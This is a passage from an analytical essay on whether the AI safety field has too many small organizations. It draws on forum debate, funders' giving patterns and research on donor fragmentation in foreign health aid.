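- Some groups with similar aims exist because their founders disagree about how to achieve them.

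Li also noticed that many of the newer organizations were one or two people trying out a service under a formal name. They could find out within months whether it worked, and negotiating a place inside an established organization would have slowed them down.

Li's exercise took only ten minutes, and she said she had no inside knowledge. Rohin Shah pointed out that the list left out most of the small AI groups, so the exercise is weak evidence about AI safety in particular. Gooen thought quite a few organizations on the same list could merge, with some AI safety groups among the easiest, but he named none for fear of upsetting them. David Nash suggested a specific change, which was to have one organization for people who run local effective altruism groups instead of many one- and two-person teams with constant turnover.

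### Whether people invent less in large organizations

In reply to Gooen, Joel McGuire cited *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* (Akcigit and Goldschlag, 2023), which linked American patents to the employment records of about 760,000 inventors. The study compared inventors hired by young firms (at most five years old) with those hired by incumbents (at least 21 years old, with at least 1,000 employees). It matched inventors who worked in the same sector, changed jobs in the same quarter, and were close in age and in their record over the previous four years.

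The results match the figures McGuire quoted, including the 12.6% gap in earnings. After the move, inventors at incumbents filed 6% fewer successful patent applications than their counterparts at young firms, and later patents cited each application 11% less often. Patenting also fell among inventors at young firms, so the 6% is an additional drop. Akcigit and Goldschlag say these estimates are not causal, since people who choose a big firm may differ in ways the records don't show. Differences in age and occupation don't seem to account for the gap, according to *Patterns of Inventor Employment and Creative Output* (2023), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

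The economists' explanation is that an incumbent may hire an inventor to keep an idea away from a rival, then leave the idea unused because an improved product would mostly replace profits the incumbent already earns. A research charity has no profitable product to protect. Its leaders might protect a favourite theory in much the same way, but patent records can't show whether they do.

The study is also a poor guide to the effects of size. Its incumbents are old and large, and Akcigit and Goldschlag report that large, *young* firms produce the patents with the highest impact. The independent technical AI safety groups in the 2025 count had a combined staff one third the size a firm needed to count as an incumbent. A merger of a dozen recent groups would be much closer to a young firm than to an incumbent.

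Research on the size of scientific teams has a similar limitation, because it defines a team as the people behind one paper, patent or piece of software, and a large organization can contain hundreds of such teams. A well-known 2019 paper by James Evans and his colleagues found that small teams more often disrupt a field, while large ones develop existing ideas. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, Evans advises funders to act like venture capitalists and back many small, "largely disconnected" efforts, most of which will fail.

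Gooen cites Convergent Research as an example of independent teams inside a larger body. He had heard that it gives its science projects, called Focused Research Organizations, legal and operational support while leaving them largely independent. We can use the portfolio formula to estimate how much that support would have to help. Suppose ten such teams share a parent that has a one-in-five chance of a disaster that ruins them all, such as a lawsuit or a terrible director. If each team's overall chance of success is still 10%, the chance of at least one success is 59%, compared with 65% for ten fully independent groups. Better support would close the gap if it raised each team's overall chance to 12.4%, which seems achievable. If the risk of shared disaster were one in two, no amount of support could close the gap, because the chance of at least one success could not exceed 50%.

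### Who would found and manage them

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks good founders are valuable but generally advises people to get experience in the field before starting an organization. Founders constantly have to judge what is worth doing with few mentors to defer to, and they may not find out when they are wrong. Nanda struggled to think of a successful AI safety organization without at least one highly experienced co-founder.

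Kidd agreed that strong researchers should found research organizations, but thought people could learn field-building and advocacy on the job. He reminded Nanda that Nanda had little mentoring experience when MATS first took him on. That decision worked out well, but people at MATS can notice a new mentor's mistakes, while an inexperienced founder has no such organization around him. Kidd accepts that many new groups will fail, which he regards as normal for start-ups. Failure is easier to accept in a small research project than in an advocacy group, whose mistakes can harm others' reputations.

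Managers are scarce as well. Gooen doesn't think new organizations solve this, because each one needs a good board and someone to run it. He suspects that established groups encourage spin-offs partly because someone else then has to find the board. Hobbhahn answered that plenty of fairly junior people could learn to lead a team of three to ten, but existing groups hire too slowly to give them the chance. Someone whose research agenda fits no existing group may have no team to manage unless they start an organization. If the agenda does fit an existing group, the argument for a new organization depends on that group being unable to take on another team. Hobbhahn and Wache showed only that growth is slow and difficult.

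## The case that funders create the problem

One anonymous reader of Gooen's essay blamed the number of small organizations entirely on Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The reader argued that nothing prevented it from giving more money to fewer groups, so it must prefer many small ones. Gooen agreed that funders have the main power. Founders can start only what somebody will pay for, and if funders keep paying for small new groups, new ones will replace any that merge. In that case, solving the problem would require funders to change how they give.

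### Short contracts

The fullest version of this argument comes from foreign aid. *The NGO Scramble* (Cooley and Ron, 2002) argues that competition for short contracts leads well-meaning aid organizations to hide problems and guard their territory. A donor hires a contractor to run a distant project, then relies largely on the contractor's own reports to judge its progress. If the contract lasts a year and the donor renews only what seems to work, an honest report of failure may cost the contractor its income. The contractor has already hired staff and rented an office, and it can recover those costs only by winning more contracts, so each additional rival makes its position less secure. Even a charity that cares only about refugees faces this pressure, because it has to stay solvent to help them.

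Their first case is Kyrgyzstan in the 1990s, where Western donors hired consulting firms to draft laws and reform state agencies, often on one-year renewable contracts. The American aid agency USAID paid one firm, Barents Group, to work on a new tax code. Kyrgyz politicians spent eighteen months altering the draft. The final version had six personal tax rates instead of the original two and let parliament exempt politically loyal regions. Tax revenue fell after the code took effect, yet in 2001 USAID renewed the firm's tax and budget project for the eighth year in a row. Donors often asked local officials whether a project should continue, so firms had good reason to overlook those officials' obstruction. Among dozens of projects, Cooley and Ron found only one that a contractor had ended because the government wasn't cooperating.

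The second case concerns the charities that worked in Goma, in what was then Zaire, after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. More than 200 relief organizations went there, where camps held about 800,000 refugees. The armed groups responsible for the genocide recruited in the camps and sold some of the aid. Staff at one respected charity, given the pseudonym "Refugee Help" in the article, knew this. But fees from the Goma contracts paid 13% of the charity's headquarters costs at the peak, and it protested little and never debated the issue internally. Threatening to stop distributing food would have achieved nothing, because another group had signalled that it would take over the contract at once. Staff also feared violence and knew they were saving lives, so money wasn't their only reason for keeping quiet. The Belgian branch of Médecins Sans Frontières stopped bidding for new Goma contracts and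 campaigned against the militants' presence in the camps.

The third case is Bosnia. The International Committee of the Red Cross had long experience of inspecting prison camps, and its inspectors insisted on private interviews and tracked each prisoner until release. United Nations soldiers and European monitors then began making their own, much laxer visits, partly to show donors that they were useful. Camp commanders could accept the easier inspection and turn the Red Cross away, saying the camp had already been inspected.

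Cooley and Ron recommend longer contracts and money that organizations can spend as they see fit. They cite Catholic Relief Services, which had other funds from Catholic dioceses and so could refuse government contracts it thought misguided. Their three cases show convincingly how the incentives work, but they don't include a comparison of short and long contracts, so they can't show how much the remedy would help. Goma also gives some support to the case for mergers. Refugee Help was powerless mainly because rivals could replace it, and a single large relief organization would have had more bargaining power. In Kyrgyzstan, though, a merged contractor on a one-year contract would have had the same reason to hide its failures.

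### Competing for donations

Competition also uses up time and money. Suppose $n$ charities compete for a fixed sum $D$, each receives a share equal to its share of all fundraising, and each cares only about its own income after fundraising costs. If every charity chooses its best level of spending given what the others spend, total spending on fundraising is

$$D\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

In theory, two charities spend half the money competing for it, and ten spend 90%. Real losses should be much smaller, because charities care about one another's work and fundraising can bring in new donors. But the theory implies that waste grows with the number of competitors, even when each behaves sensibly.

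A funder can reduce the waste by making its application less work. In 2026, grantmaking.ai, a small AI safety funding round, received 581 applications and gave $1 million to 33 projects, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's funders. If each application took ten hours, applicants spent 176 hours per funded project. The training organization BlueDot Impact says its form for career grants takes 45 minutes. At 45 minutes per application, the total would be 13 hours per funded project.

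### Charities beside a public health service

Donor-paid charities can also weaken organizations that don't compete with them for grants. *International NGOs and primary health care in Mozambique* (Pfeiffer, 2003) describes how this happened in one province during the 1990s. Pfeiffer spent three and a half years in the region coordinating projects for an American health agency, so he took part in much of what he criticizes.

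Mid-level staff in the public health service earned about $50 a month. Foreign charities paid trained health workers $500 to $1,500, and some staff left to join them. Others stayed but came to depend on the daily allowances that charities paid for field trips and training. Agencies competing for their time drove the overnight rate up from about $3 in 1992 to nearly $15 in 1998. By then, a week of allowances was worth more than a month's salary. Villages had previously fed and housed the mobile vaccination teams, but after charities introduced allowances, health workers often refused to travel when a project ended and the payments stopped.

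Every January the province held a meeting for agencies to divide up the work. The meeting did little good because the agencies arrived with plans their donors had already approved. One year Pfeiffer's agency and another charity both had money for overlapping reproductive health projects in the provincial capital. Each risked losing its grant if it changed its plans, so each offered health officials extra paid work in return for their support. A senior official from the national ministry finally split the projects between them.

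The charities were only partly to blame. Under an economic programme backed by the International Monetary Fund, nurses' pay had fallen from $110 a month in 1991 to under $40 in 1996, and spending limits prevented the government from using aid to raise it. The charities would have attracted fewer workers if public salaries had been higher. Donors continued to favour charities long afterwards. Pfeiffer and Chapman (2019), in *NGOs, austerity, and universal health coverage in Mozambique*, report that the American AIDS programme PEPFAR brought in nearly $500 million a year from 2004, about as much as the health ministry's whole budget. PEPFAR helped thousands of people get treatment, but more than 90% of its money bypassed the government's budget and went to charities and other outside organizations.

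AI safety has no comparable public service that could lose staff. A researcher who leaves one nonprofit for another usually keeps doing safety work, so this part of the argument applies only weakly to AI safety.

### Why health aid stays fragmented

Donors have repeatedly promised to work together, with little effect. Spicer and colleagues interviewed twenty experts from donor agencies, governments, international bodies and research institutions, including seven who represented low- or middle-income countries. They grouped the explanations for the lack of progress from these interviews and the published literature into five causes: the growing number of organizations, weak global leadership, donors' conflicting interests, lopsided accountability, and unequal power between rich and poor countries.

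Funders cause much of this problem. Interviewees said that some rich countries prefer a weak World Health Organization (WHO) because a strong one would reduce their influence. A government official estimated that 80% of the WHO's budget came from donations, and others complained about the conditions attached to them. One academic recalled that donors could have given the WHO their money for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, but created the Global Fund instead because they had lost confidence in the WHO.

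Aid agencies like funds for particular diseases partly because they answer to politicians and taxpayers at home, who want results they can understand and credit to their own country. A programme for one disease can report within a few years how many people it has treated. Better training or management for a whole health service may do as much good, but the results take longer and no single donor can claim them. HIV received 24% of health aid in 2017, although it was only the eighth leading cause of early death. That ranking makes the spending look more excessive than it was, because treatment funded by donors had helped to reduce deaths from HIV. Work to strengthen health systems received 11%, down from 16% in 2001.

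The organizations that receive the money also want to survive. An academic told Spicer and colleagues that "fragmentation is good for many actors", because institutions such as Gavi and the Global Fund support a large number of careers. The researchers also cite an observation that in fifty years of aid no major global health agency had closed or merged. Reform agreements are voluntary and often depend on one champion. An interviewee said that a partnership launched in 2007 to coordinate health aid had faded after its chief supporter, Gordon Brown, left office as Britain's prime minister.

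The study collected interviewees' explanations but didn't test them, so it doesn't show which of the five causes matters most. But if the interviewees are right about donors, merging two health funds wouldn't change the donors' motives, and a government that wanted its own programme could start another. AI safety's large donors are mostly private and have no voters to impress, but they may also want results they can claim as their own.

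### Early bets and yearly grants

Peter Wildeford, an executive at Rethink Priorities, told Gooen that funders in effective altruism encourage small organizations in two ways. They like to bet on new groups, which are usually small, and hesitate to give large sums to large ones. Most also avoid multi-year commitments. An organization that gets $1 million this year without knowing whether it will get the same next year can't safely hire a large permanent staff. Wildeford thought funders' preference for new groups over large ones was probably sensible, because large grants should have to meet a higher standard and a group that began well may have been partly lucky, in which case its later work will tend to be less impressive.

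Wildeford exempted Open Philanthropy from the complaint about short commitments. Ben West asked whether it really preferred early bets, and Wildeford said he thought so but that it was hard to be sure. West pointed out that the Centre for Effective Altruism was one of its larger grantees, and said he hadn't noticed Open Philanthropy becoming disproportionately reluctant to fund the centre as its budget grew.

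Gooen saw one good reason to fund many tiny groups, which was to learn which ones deserve to grow. Funders following that plan would explain it to the groups at the start, encourage the successful ones to expand and quickly stop funding the rest. He didn't believe funders were doing this. Greg S, the Australian manager, said uncertain funding made recruitment harder, because good candidates lost interest when he explained that his organization relied on a series of short grants.

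All of this dates from 2023, and the largest funder has since changed how it gives. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* announced a three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. That is more than double what Coefficient Giving had given Epoch over the previous four years. Its staff had also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Both groups were on Rohin Shah's list of small organizations that might merge, and both will now get the money to grow large without merging. This fits the view that funders largely decide how big organizations become.

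### Who pays for AI safety

These are the funders in Manifund's table as of 1 November 2026, with amounts in millions of dollars:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
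| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |

Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give. Until 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed money from one donor, Jaan Tallinn.

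Coefficient's share of the total falls from 72% in 2025 to an expected 54% in 2026. If missing figures are counted as zero, the fragmentation index for funders rises from about 0.46 to 0.67, equivalent to going from about two equal funders to three. The index for how staff are spread across technical AI safety groups was 0.97, equivalent to 31 equal organizations. The field therefore has few important funders and many recipients, whereas a single health ministry may have 25 donors.

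The 2026 index is only approximate, for three reasons:

- **Overlap.** Some money appears in more than one row. Coefficient gave BlueDot a $25.6 million grant in 2025, for example, and BlueDot now makes grants itself. Moskovitz also paid for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026. Moving that sum to Coefficient's row reduces the index to 0.65.
- **Forecasts.** The 2026 figures include plans and guesses. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate, and by 1 November it had not published a list of its AI grants. Without it, the index is 0.58.
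- **Scope.** Manifund describes Coefficient's $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks, which would include work outside AI. Coefficient Giving says it expects to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding alone. If only $800 million were for AI, the index would be 0.72.

All of these values are higher than the one for 2025, so the funding probably did become less concentrated.

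In the 2025 figures, Coefficient supplied nearly three quarters of the money, so separate donors each wanting their own project can't be the main reason AI safety has so many small groups. Funders' choices about what to support must matter more. But if Coefficient refused to support any tiny groups, smaller funders could still keep most of them open. The 38 technical groups with five people or fewer employ about 120 people. At an assumed $200,000 a person, they need $24 million a year, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund could have covered in 2025 with $11 million to spare.

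### Small grants and very large ones

In its 2026 main round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million across 115 grants to 114 organizations, an average of about $550,000 each. Many of these organizations already existed, so the round is evidence that the fund supports a scattered field, but not that it created one.

Other funders aim to create organizations. EA Funds, a charity programme that runs several grant funds, closed its Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026 and started the Transformative AI Fund. The old fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. The new fund supports individuals and early-stage projects, typically with grants below $150,000. EA Funds argues that many people will found something only if they can get early money without months of uncertain fundraising, and that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether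 a pilot project happens. This is close to saying that funders control how many organizations there are, although EA Funds sees this as a reason to fund more of them.

Coefficient Giving launched a much bigger effort, Project Tailwind, on 9 September 2026. It invites founders to start AI safety organizations and offers $200,000 to $2 million to begin, $2 million to $20 million for the next stage, and $20 million to more than $200 million to expand. On its *Project Tailwind* page, Coefficient Giving also promises talent scouts and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. In its September announcement, it said that when an organization ought to exist and doesn't, helping to create it is part of a funder's job. Project Tailwind is a clear example of a funder deliberately increasing the number of organizations.

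But new organizations need not be small. Coefficient recently gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant is two and a half times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole main round. Coefficient's expected $1 billion for 2026 would pay for about 1,800 grants of that fund's average size, or six the size of Resolution's.

A shortage of grantmakers also favours large grants. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI grantmaking teams. If they give away $1 billion, that is about $23 million each, or $2.3 million per grant if each person handles ten grants a year. The average grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million. Coefficient has also passed some small grants to others. In September 2026 it gave BlueDot its programme for people changing careers, along with money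 to run it. Wildeford's early bets may therefore increasingly come from BlueDot, EA Funds and similar bodies, while the largest funder concentrates on bigger organizations.

### Whether new needs require new organizations

Funders can reply that they create organizations because the work needs doing. The Project Tailwind page points out that aviation has incident investigators, medicine has trial regulators and finance has independent auditors, and that until recently AI had no equivalent. Health funders have a similar defence. Spicer and colleagues attribute much of the growth in health organizations to cross-border diseases, which countries can't deal with alone, and to disappointment with existing agencies. New bodies also brought new money and technology.

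This is a good reason to fund the work, but an existing group could often do it by adding a team. The case for a separate organization is strongest when the work requires independence, since an auditor or incident investigator is of little use if it belongs to the organization it is reviewing.

Funders could find out whether they need new organizations or new teams at existing ones by letting both compete for the same grants. The Transformative AI Fund accepts applications from new organizations and from existing ones with new projects. Project Tailwind is aimed at founders, which may lead a capable researcher to start an organization when a new team at an existing one would have done as well. But Coefficient also gives large sums to established groups through its ordinary grants, so the researcher's employer could still apply for funding.

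EA Funds also argues that funders should start organizations early, because they take years to build. It expects far more money to arrive as people grow rich from AI, and it thinks the field has too few organizations to use it. If the forecast is wrong, many new groups could run short of money at the same time. Even if it is right, funders could prepare by expanding the best existing groups, as Coefficient is doing with Epoch and Redwood.

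### One large funder or two

In 2026, the prospect of new money also raised the question of whether it would be better for Coefficient Giving to double in size or for a second funder to grow as large as Coefficient is now.

The first argument for having two funders is that grantees depend heavily on their funder. Coefficient's expected giving for 2026 is four times that of the next funder on Manifund's list and at least ten times that of most others. If Coefficient drops a large grantee, few other funders could replace the money, so one programme officer's mistake may close a good organization. Leaders may therefore plan their work around what that officer is likely to approve. A scandal or financial loss at Coefficient would also affect nearly everyone in the field at once, on a larger scale than the collapse of FTX did.

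Suppose each funder has a 20% chance of declining to renew a grant. An organization with one funder has a 20% chance of losing all its funding. If two funders each pay half and decide independently, that chance falls to 4%, but the organization has a 32% chance of losing half. Its chance of losing at least some funding therefore rises from 20% to 36%. It also has to write two applications and two sets of reports, a burden that reformers of health aid have spent decades trying to reduce.

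Two funders can also correct each other's refusals. If each has a 60% chance of approving a good project, the chance that at least one does is 84%. Harmful projects also become more likely to get funded, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If each funder has a 10% chance of backing a harmful project by mistake, the chance that it gets money is 19% with two funders and 75% with thirteen, the number in the table. Both effects shrink if the funders think alike, as they may if the second hires its staff from the first. The second funder is quite likely to do so because experienced grantmakers are scarce, and if it hired elsewhere, it might make worse decisions for a few years.

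Judging by the numbers, a few large funders are on balance better than one or very many. A second funder reduces a grantee's risk of losing all its funding more than any later one does, while each additional funder adds paperwork and another chance that someone will fund a harmful project. Funders can reduce that chance by telling one another why they rejected an applicant. Otherwise, a group that fails a careful review can go to a less demanding funder, much as the Bosnian camp commanders chose the more lenient inspectors.

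## Does fragmentation make aid work worse?

The cases from Goma and Mozambique show how competing donors and charities can do damage, but not whether countries with many donors generally do worse than countries with few. Economists and political scientists have studied this by comparing countries, provinces and villages. If fragmentation does no measurable harm in health aid, decades of complaints about it are a poor reason to want fewer organizations in any other field.

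Fragmentation has increased. According to *Dissecting Aid Fragmentation* (Carlitz and Ziaja, 2021), the average recipient country had 12 donors in 1995 and 30 in 2013, counting multilateral agencies and the governments of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. This happened even though donors and recipients had agreed in the 2005 Paris Declaration that excessive fragmentation makes aid less effective and that donors should divide up the work.

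### Hiring away officials

When donors hire a government's administrators to run their own projects, the civil service may get worse. Knack and Rahman model this hiring decision in *Donor fragmentation and bureaucratic quality in aid recipients*. The donor gains an able manager, but the government loses one, which makes other projects in the country harder to run. A donor that funds most of those projects bears most of the loss, while a donor with only a few can ignore it.

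A simplified version of the reasoning needs four quantities. Let $b$ be the benefit to a donor's own projects from hiring one official, and $h$ the total harm to all aid projects in the country. Let $s$ be the donor's share of those projects, and $a$ the weight it gives to other donors' projects, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as its own). The donor hires the official if

$$b > h\,[\,s + a(1-s)\,]$$

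Suppose hiring the official is worth 10 to the donor, and the official's departure does 30 of harm across all donors' projects. A sole donor counts the full 30 and leaves the official in the ministry. A donor with a fifth of the projects and no interest in the others counts only 6, so it hires the official. If the same donor gave other projects 30% of the weight it gives its own, it would count 13.2 and not hire. Larger shares and more altruism both make donors less likely to hire officials away from the civil service, as Knack and Rahman's model also predicts.

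They tested the model on an index of bureaucratic quality in aid-receiving countries from 1982 to 2001, and found that declines in quality were associated with more fragmented aid. This fits what Pfeiffer saw in Mozambique, where charities paid health workers many times the public salary. But the index rates a whole civil service and doesn't record whether workers changed jobs. Causation could also run the other way. Donors who lose confidence in a declining government may stop giving through its treasury and set up separate projects, which would bring in more donors with small shares.

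### Growth and corruption

Kimura, Mori and Sawada (2012), in *Aid Proliferation and Economic Growth*, looked for harm to the economy. They took an existing dataset on aid and growth and added an index of donor concentration, which is high when a few donors give most of the money. In outline, their equation was

$$\text{growth} = \beta_1 A + \beta_2 C + \beta_3 (A \times C) + \text{other factors}$$

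where $A$ is the amount of aid and $C$ is concentration. An extra unit of aid then goes with $\beta_1 + \beta_3 C$ of extra growth, so a positive $\beta_3$ means that aid does more good when fewer donors supply it. Kimura and colleagues concluded that concentration helps growth and proliferation hinders it. Carlitz and Ziaja, who review this literature, note that the damage appeared greatest in Africa. They also describe a 2009 study by Djankov, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol of 112 developing countries between 1960 and 1999. In countries with more donors, aid did less for growth and governments were more corrupt.

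Growth is a poor test of health aid, though. Studies of this kind usually combine all aid, much of which was never meant to raise growth, such as emergency relief and money that donors give for political or commercial reasons. The sums may also be too small to show up in national income. A vaccination programme can save many children without any visible effect on growth over the next few years.

*Aid Fragmentation and Corruption*, by Child, Wright and Xiao, avoids some of these problems by comparing districts within Afghanistan. It combines NATO records of aid projects with quarterly opinion surveys and American military data on violence. When a single donor supplied a district's aid, the aid seemed to reduce corruption and conflict and to improve public opinion. These benefits disappeared when there were many donors. But at moderate levels of aid, having several donors seemed to improve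 local institutions.

Their explanation is that donors set one another a good example when funding is moderate and competition is low. When many donors spend a lot of money, they compete for projects, choose worse ones and supervise them less. That is plausible, but aid often followed military plans, so a district may have had many donors because the coalition was fighting hard for it. The surveys also measured perceived corruption, which may differ from actual corruption. Even so, the study gives a good reason not to judge fragmentation by the number of donors alone, since the same number did harm or good depending on how much they spent.

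### Why a moderate number might be best

Han and Koenig-Archibugi (2015), in *Aid fragmentation or aid pluralism?*, started from the idea that donors with different views might help a government choose better policies. They compared the number of health donors with child survival in 110 low- and middle-income countries between 1990 and 2010. Child survival was higher in countries with a moderate number of donors than in those with few or many.

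A U-shape makes sense if each new donor adds less than the last. A health ministry with one donor has to accept that donor's ideas or go without aid. A few more donors give the ministry alternatives, but a twentieth is unlikely to suggest anything new and still wants its own reports and meetings.

The simplest equation for such a curve is

$$M = k - bN + cN^2$$

where $M$ is child mortality, $N$ is the number of donors and the other letters are positive constants. Mortality is lowest at $N = b/2c$. With invented values of $b = 2$ and $c = 0.1$, the turning point is ten donors. Going from five donors to ten would lower mortality by 2.5 deaths per 1,000 births, and going from ten to twenty would raise it by 10.

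A turning point estimated in this way is an unreliable basis for policy. If extra donors stopped helping beyond some number, the true curve would flatten, but an equation of this form might still bend upwards at the far end to fit the data. The few countries with very many donors also strongly influence where the curve turns. The best number of donors probably varies with the size of the country and the skill of its ministry.

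Han and Koenig-Archibugi used the generalized method of moments (GMM), which can help when cause and effect run in both directions. Donors may reduce child deaths, but child deaths also attract donors. Studies that follow countries over time usually deal with this by using figures from earlier years to predict the current number of donors, then testing whether the predicted number is correlated with mortality. An epidemic this year may bring in new donors, but it can't have changed how many there were five years ago. The method still fails if the earlier figures are related to today's mortality in some other way. For example, donors might have arrived early in countries whose governments were already planning to build clinics.

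### Different measures, different answers

In 2015 Gehring, Michaelowa, Dreher and Spörri re-examined the evidence using several measures of fragmentation. They found no harm to economic growth that held up when they changed the measure or method, and no harm to primary school enrolment. Öhler (2017), in *A Micro-Level Analysis of the Effects of Aid Fragmentation and Aid Alignment*, called theirs the most comprehensive study at the time and used similar measures in his own work on Cambodia.

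The choice of measure matters because the usual ones can disagree about which of two places is more fragmented. Suppose five donors in Province A give 60%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10% of its health aid. In Province B, four donors give 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. Öhler's five measures would compare them as follows:

| Measure | Province A | Province B | More fragmented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of donors | 5 | 4 | A |
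| Minor donors (those outside the group of largest donors that together give at least 90%) | 1 | 0 | A |
| Herfindahl index (higher means more concentrated) | 0.40 | 0.26 | B |
| Largest donor's share | 60% | 30% | B |
| Largest donor's lead over the next | 50 points | 0 points | B |

Each measure suits a different theory of what goes wrong. The number of donors is the best guide to paperwork. The largest donor's share is a better guide to whether anyone takes responsibility for the overall result, because a dominant donor has more of its reputation at stake. A dominant donor also has a stronger reason to accept the risks of using a government's own accounting systems, since it gets more of the benefit when those systems improve. If a study finds harm on one measure and none on another, the difference may therefore be a clue to the cause. It could also be a coincidence, which becomes more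 likely as researchers try more measures.

### Brothers and sisters in Cambodia

National figures also don't show whether thirty donors have divided a country sensibly between them or are all working in the same province. Öhler therefore looked at Cambodia's 24 provinces. Between 2005 and 2012, 34 official donors ran 272 health projects in the country, and 86 international charities ran others.

His data on infant deaths came from a 2014 national survey that asked women when each of their children was born and whether any had died. It covered 11,203 children born between 2006 and 2013. About 37 in every 1,000 died before their first birthday, but the rate ranged from 13 in the capital to 95 in two northern provinces.

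Öhler compared children of the same mother, because those provinces differ in much more than their donors and comparing them directly would have been misleading. If a woman had one child when her province had six health donors and another when it had ten, he could check whether the second child was less likely to survive. This removes the effect of anything that stayed the same between the births, such as the distance to the capital. He also allowed for the child's sex and birth order, twins, and the amount of aid per person. The comparison requires at least two births per mother in the period, which left 6,338 children of 2,852 mothers.

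None of the five measures had a statistically significant effect. Öhler concluded that fragmentation was "of no consequence" for health in the provinces, but his estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large effect. One additional donor was associated with about 3 more infant deaths per 1,000 births, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 9 fewer to 15 more. Fifteen more deaths would be an increase of about 40% on the average rate. The estimates for the concentration measures are even less precise, and they point in different directions.

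The aid figures may also have hidden an effect. They show what donors promised, and Öhler had to spread each promise evenly over the life of the project. He divided the money for nationwide projects, which were about half the total, among the provinces by population. The money may have gone to different places or arrived in different years.

Öhler thinks fragmentation may have done little harm because Cambodia's health donors were unusually well coordinated. In his data, infant mortality was lower where more of the aid came through shared arrangements. If he is right, we can't learn from Cambodia what happens when dozens of donors don't try to coordinate.

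### Better across countries, worse within them

Carlitz and Ziaja compared fragmentation at both levels. Their national data cover 152 countries from 1995 to 2014, in three-year periods, and count every donor that committed at least $100,000 a year to health. They tested whether child mortality was lower in the period after a country had more donors, allowing for income, population, civil war and lasting differences between countries.

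Each additional health donor was associated with about one fewer child death per 1,000 births, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 1.6. The difference was almost as large, at 0.9, after adjusting for the amount of aid per person. In the same test for governance aid, which pays for things like better public administration and civil society groups, ten additional donors were associated with a rise of about 0.1 in the government's effectiveness score. That is small on a scale that ran from −2.2 to 2.0 in the data.

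This result can be consistent with the U-shape, because Carlitz and Ziaja's equation fits a straight line, which can't change direction. If most countries had fewer donors than the turning point, the line would show a benefit from more donors even though a few countries had too many.

The results for health were different within countries. In Sierra Leone and Nigeria, places with more health donors had worse health outcomes, while places with more governance donors had better governance. The published version, *Harmony or Cacophony?* (2024), keeps both conclusions.

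A country can have more health donors than another nationally but fewer in each local area. Between 2004 and 2013, Nigeria had 27 health donors on its national list and Sierra Leone had 19, but Nigeria's states had between 2 and 8 each, while Sierra Leone's districts had between 8 and 18.

The results for child survival can also both be true. For example, child mortality in country A might fall by 22% in a district with two donors and by 18% in one with four. In country B, it might fall by 34% in a district with eight donors and by 26% in one with twelve. The average fall is larger in country B, which has more donors (30%, compared with 20% in country A), but within each country mortality falls less in the district with more donors.

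Real countries could show this pattern if donors help nationally but get in one another's way locally. Governments usually make health policy in the capital, where a choice of donors may lead to better ideas and more money for the whole country. The costs arise locally, when several projects compete for the same nurses and the same official's time. A survey of 4,100 Nigerian civil servants offers some support for this explanation. In states with more health donors, officials in the health sector reported more pressure to change the location or design of projects and more trouble finding good contractors. In states with more governance donors, civil servants reported less pressure and less rule-breaking.

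Carlitz and Ziaja suggest that governance donors do less harm because their results are hard to measure, so their staff can use their own judgement and don't have to pursue quick, countable successes. The survey can't rule out the simpler explanation that governance donors prefer states whose offices are already well run.

The local health results also have a less worrying possible explanation. Donors may have gone to the districts where children's health was hardest to improve, in which case crowding would coincide with bad results without causing them. Sierra Leone had only 14 districts at the time, and Nigeria has 36 states and a capital territory, so a few unusual places could also have a large influence on the results. Not all local studies agree. Carlitz and Ziaja cite a 2017 study of Malawi in which areas with more health donors had larger falls in malaria, and more people there said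 their health care was better than adequate.

### Donors choose where to work

Almost all of these studies have the same basic problem, because donors are not assigned to countries at random. If donors favor well-run countries, fragmentation will look helpful, and if they favor the countries with the greatest needs, it will look harmful. Among the countries with many governance donors, Ethiopia and Rwanda became better governed between the two decades that Carlitz and Ziaja compared, while South Africa and Zimbabwe became worse governed. Rwanda's donors may have improved its government, or they may have come because they already thought it was capable.

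Researchers have partial remedies. Comparing a country with itself over time, or a child with a brother or sister, removes the influence of anything that stays the same between the two. Measuring donors in one period and results in the next makes it less likely that the results attracted the donors. But neither remedy deals with a change that affects both the number of donors and the results. Suppose a capable new health minister takes office, persuades five donors to come, and reorganizes the clinics. If child mortality falls a few years later, researchers using these methods will attribute the fall to the donors, even if it was entirely due to the minister.

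Another difficulty is that a new donor usually brings more money, so a study that ignores the amount of aid may mistake the benefit of that money for a benefit of having more donors. Reformers need to know what would happen if fewer donors gave the same total, which is a reason to control for the amount. However, Carlitz and Ziaja point out that doing so can introduce a new bias, because the amount depends partly on the number of donors.

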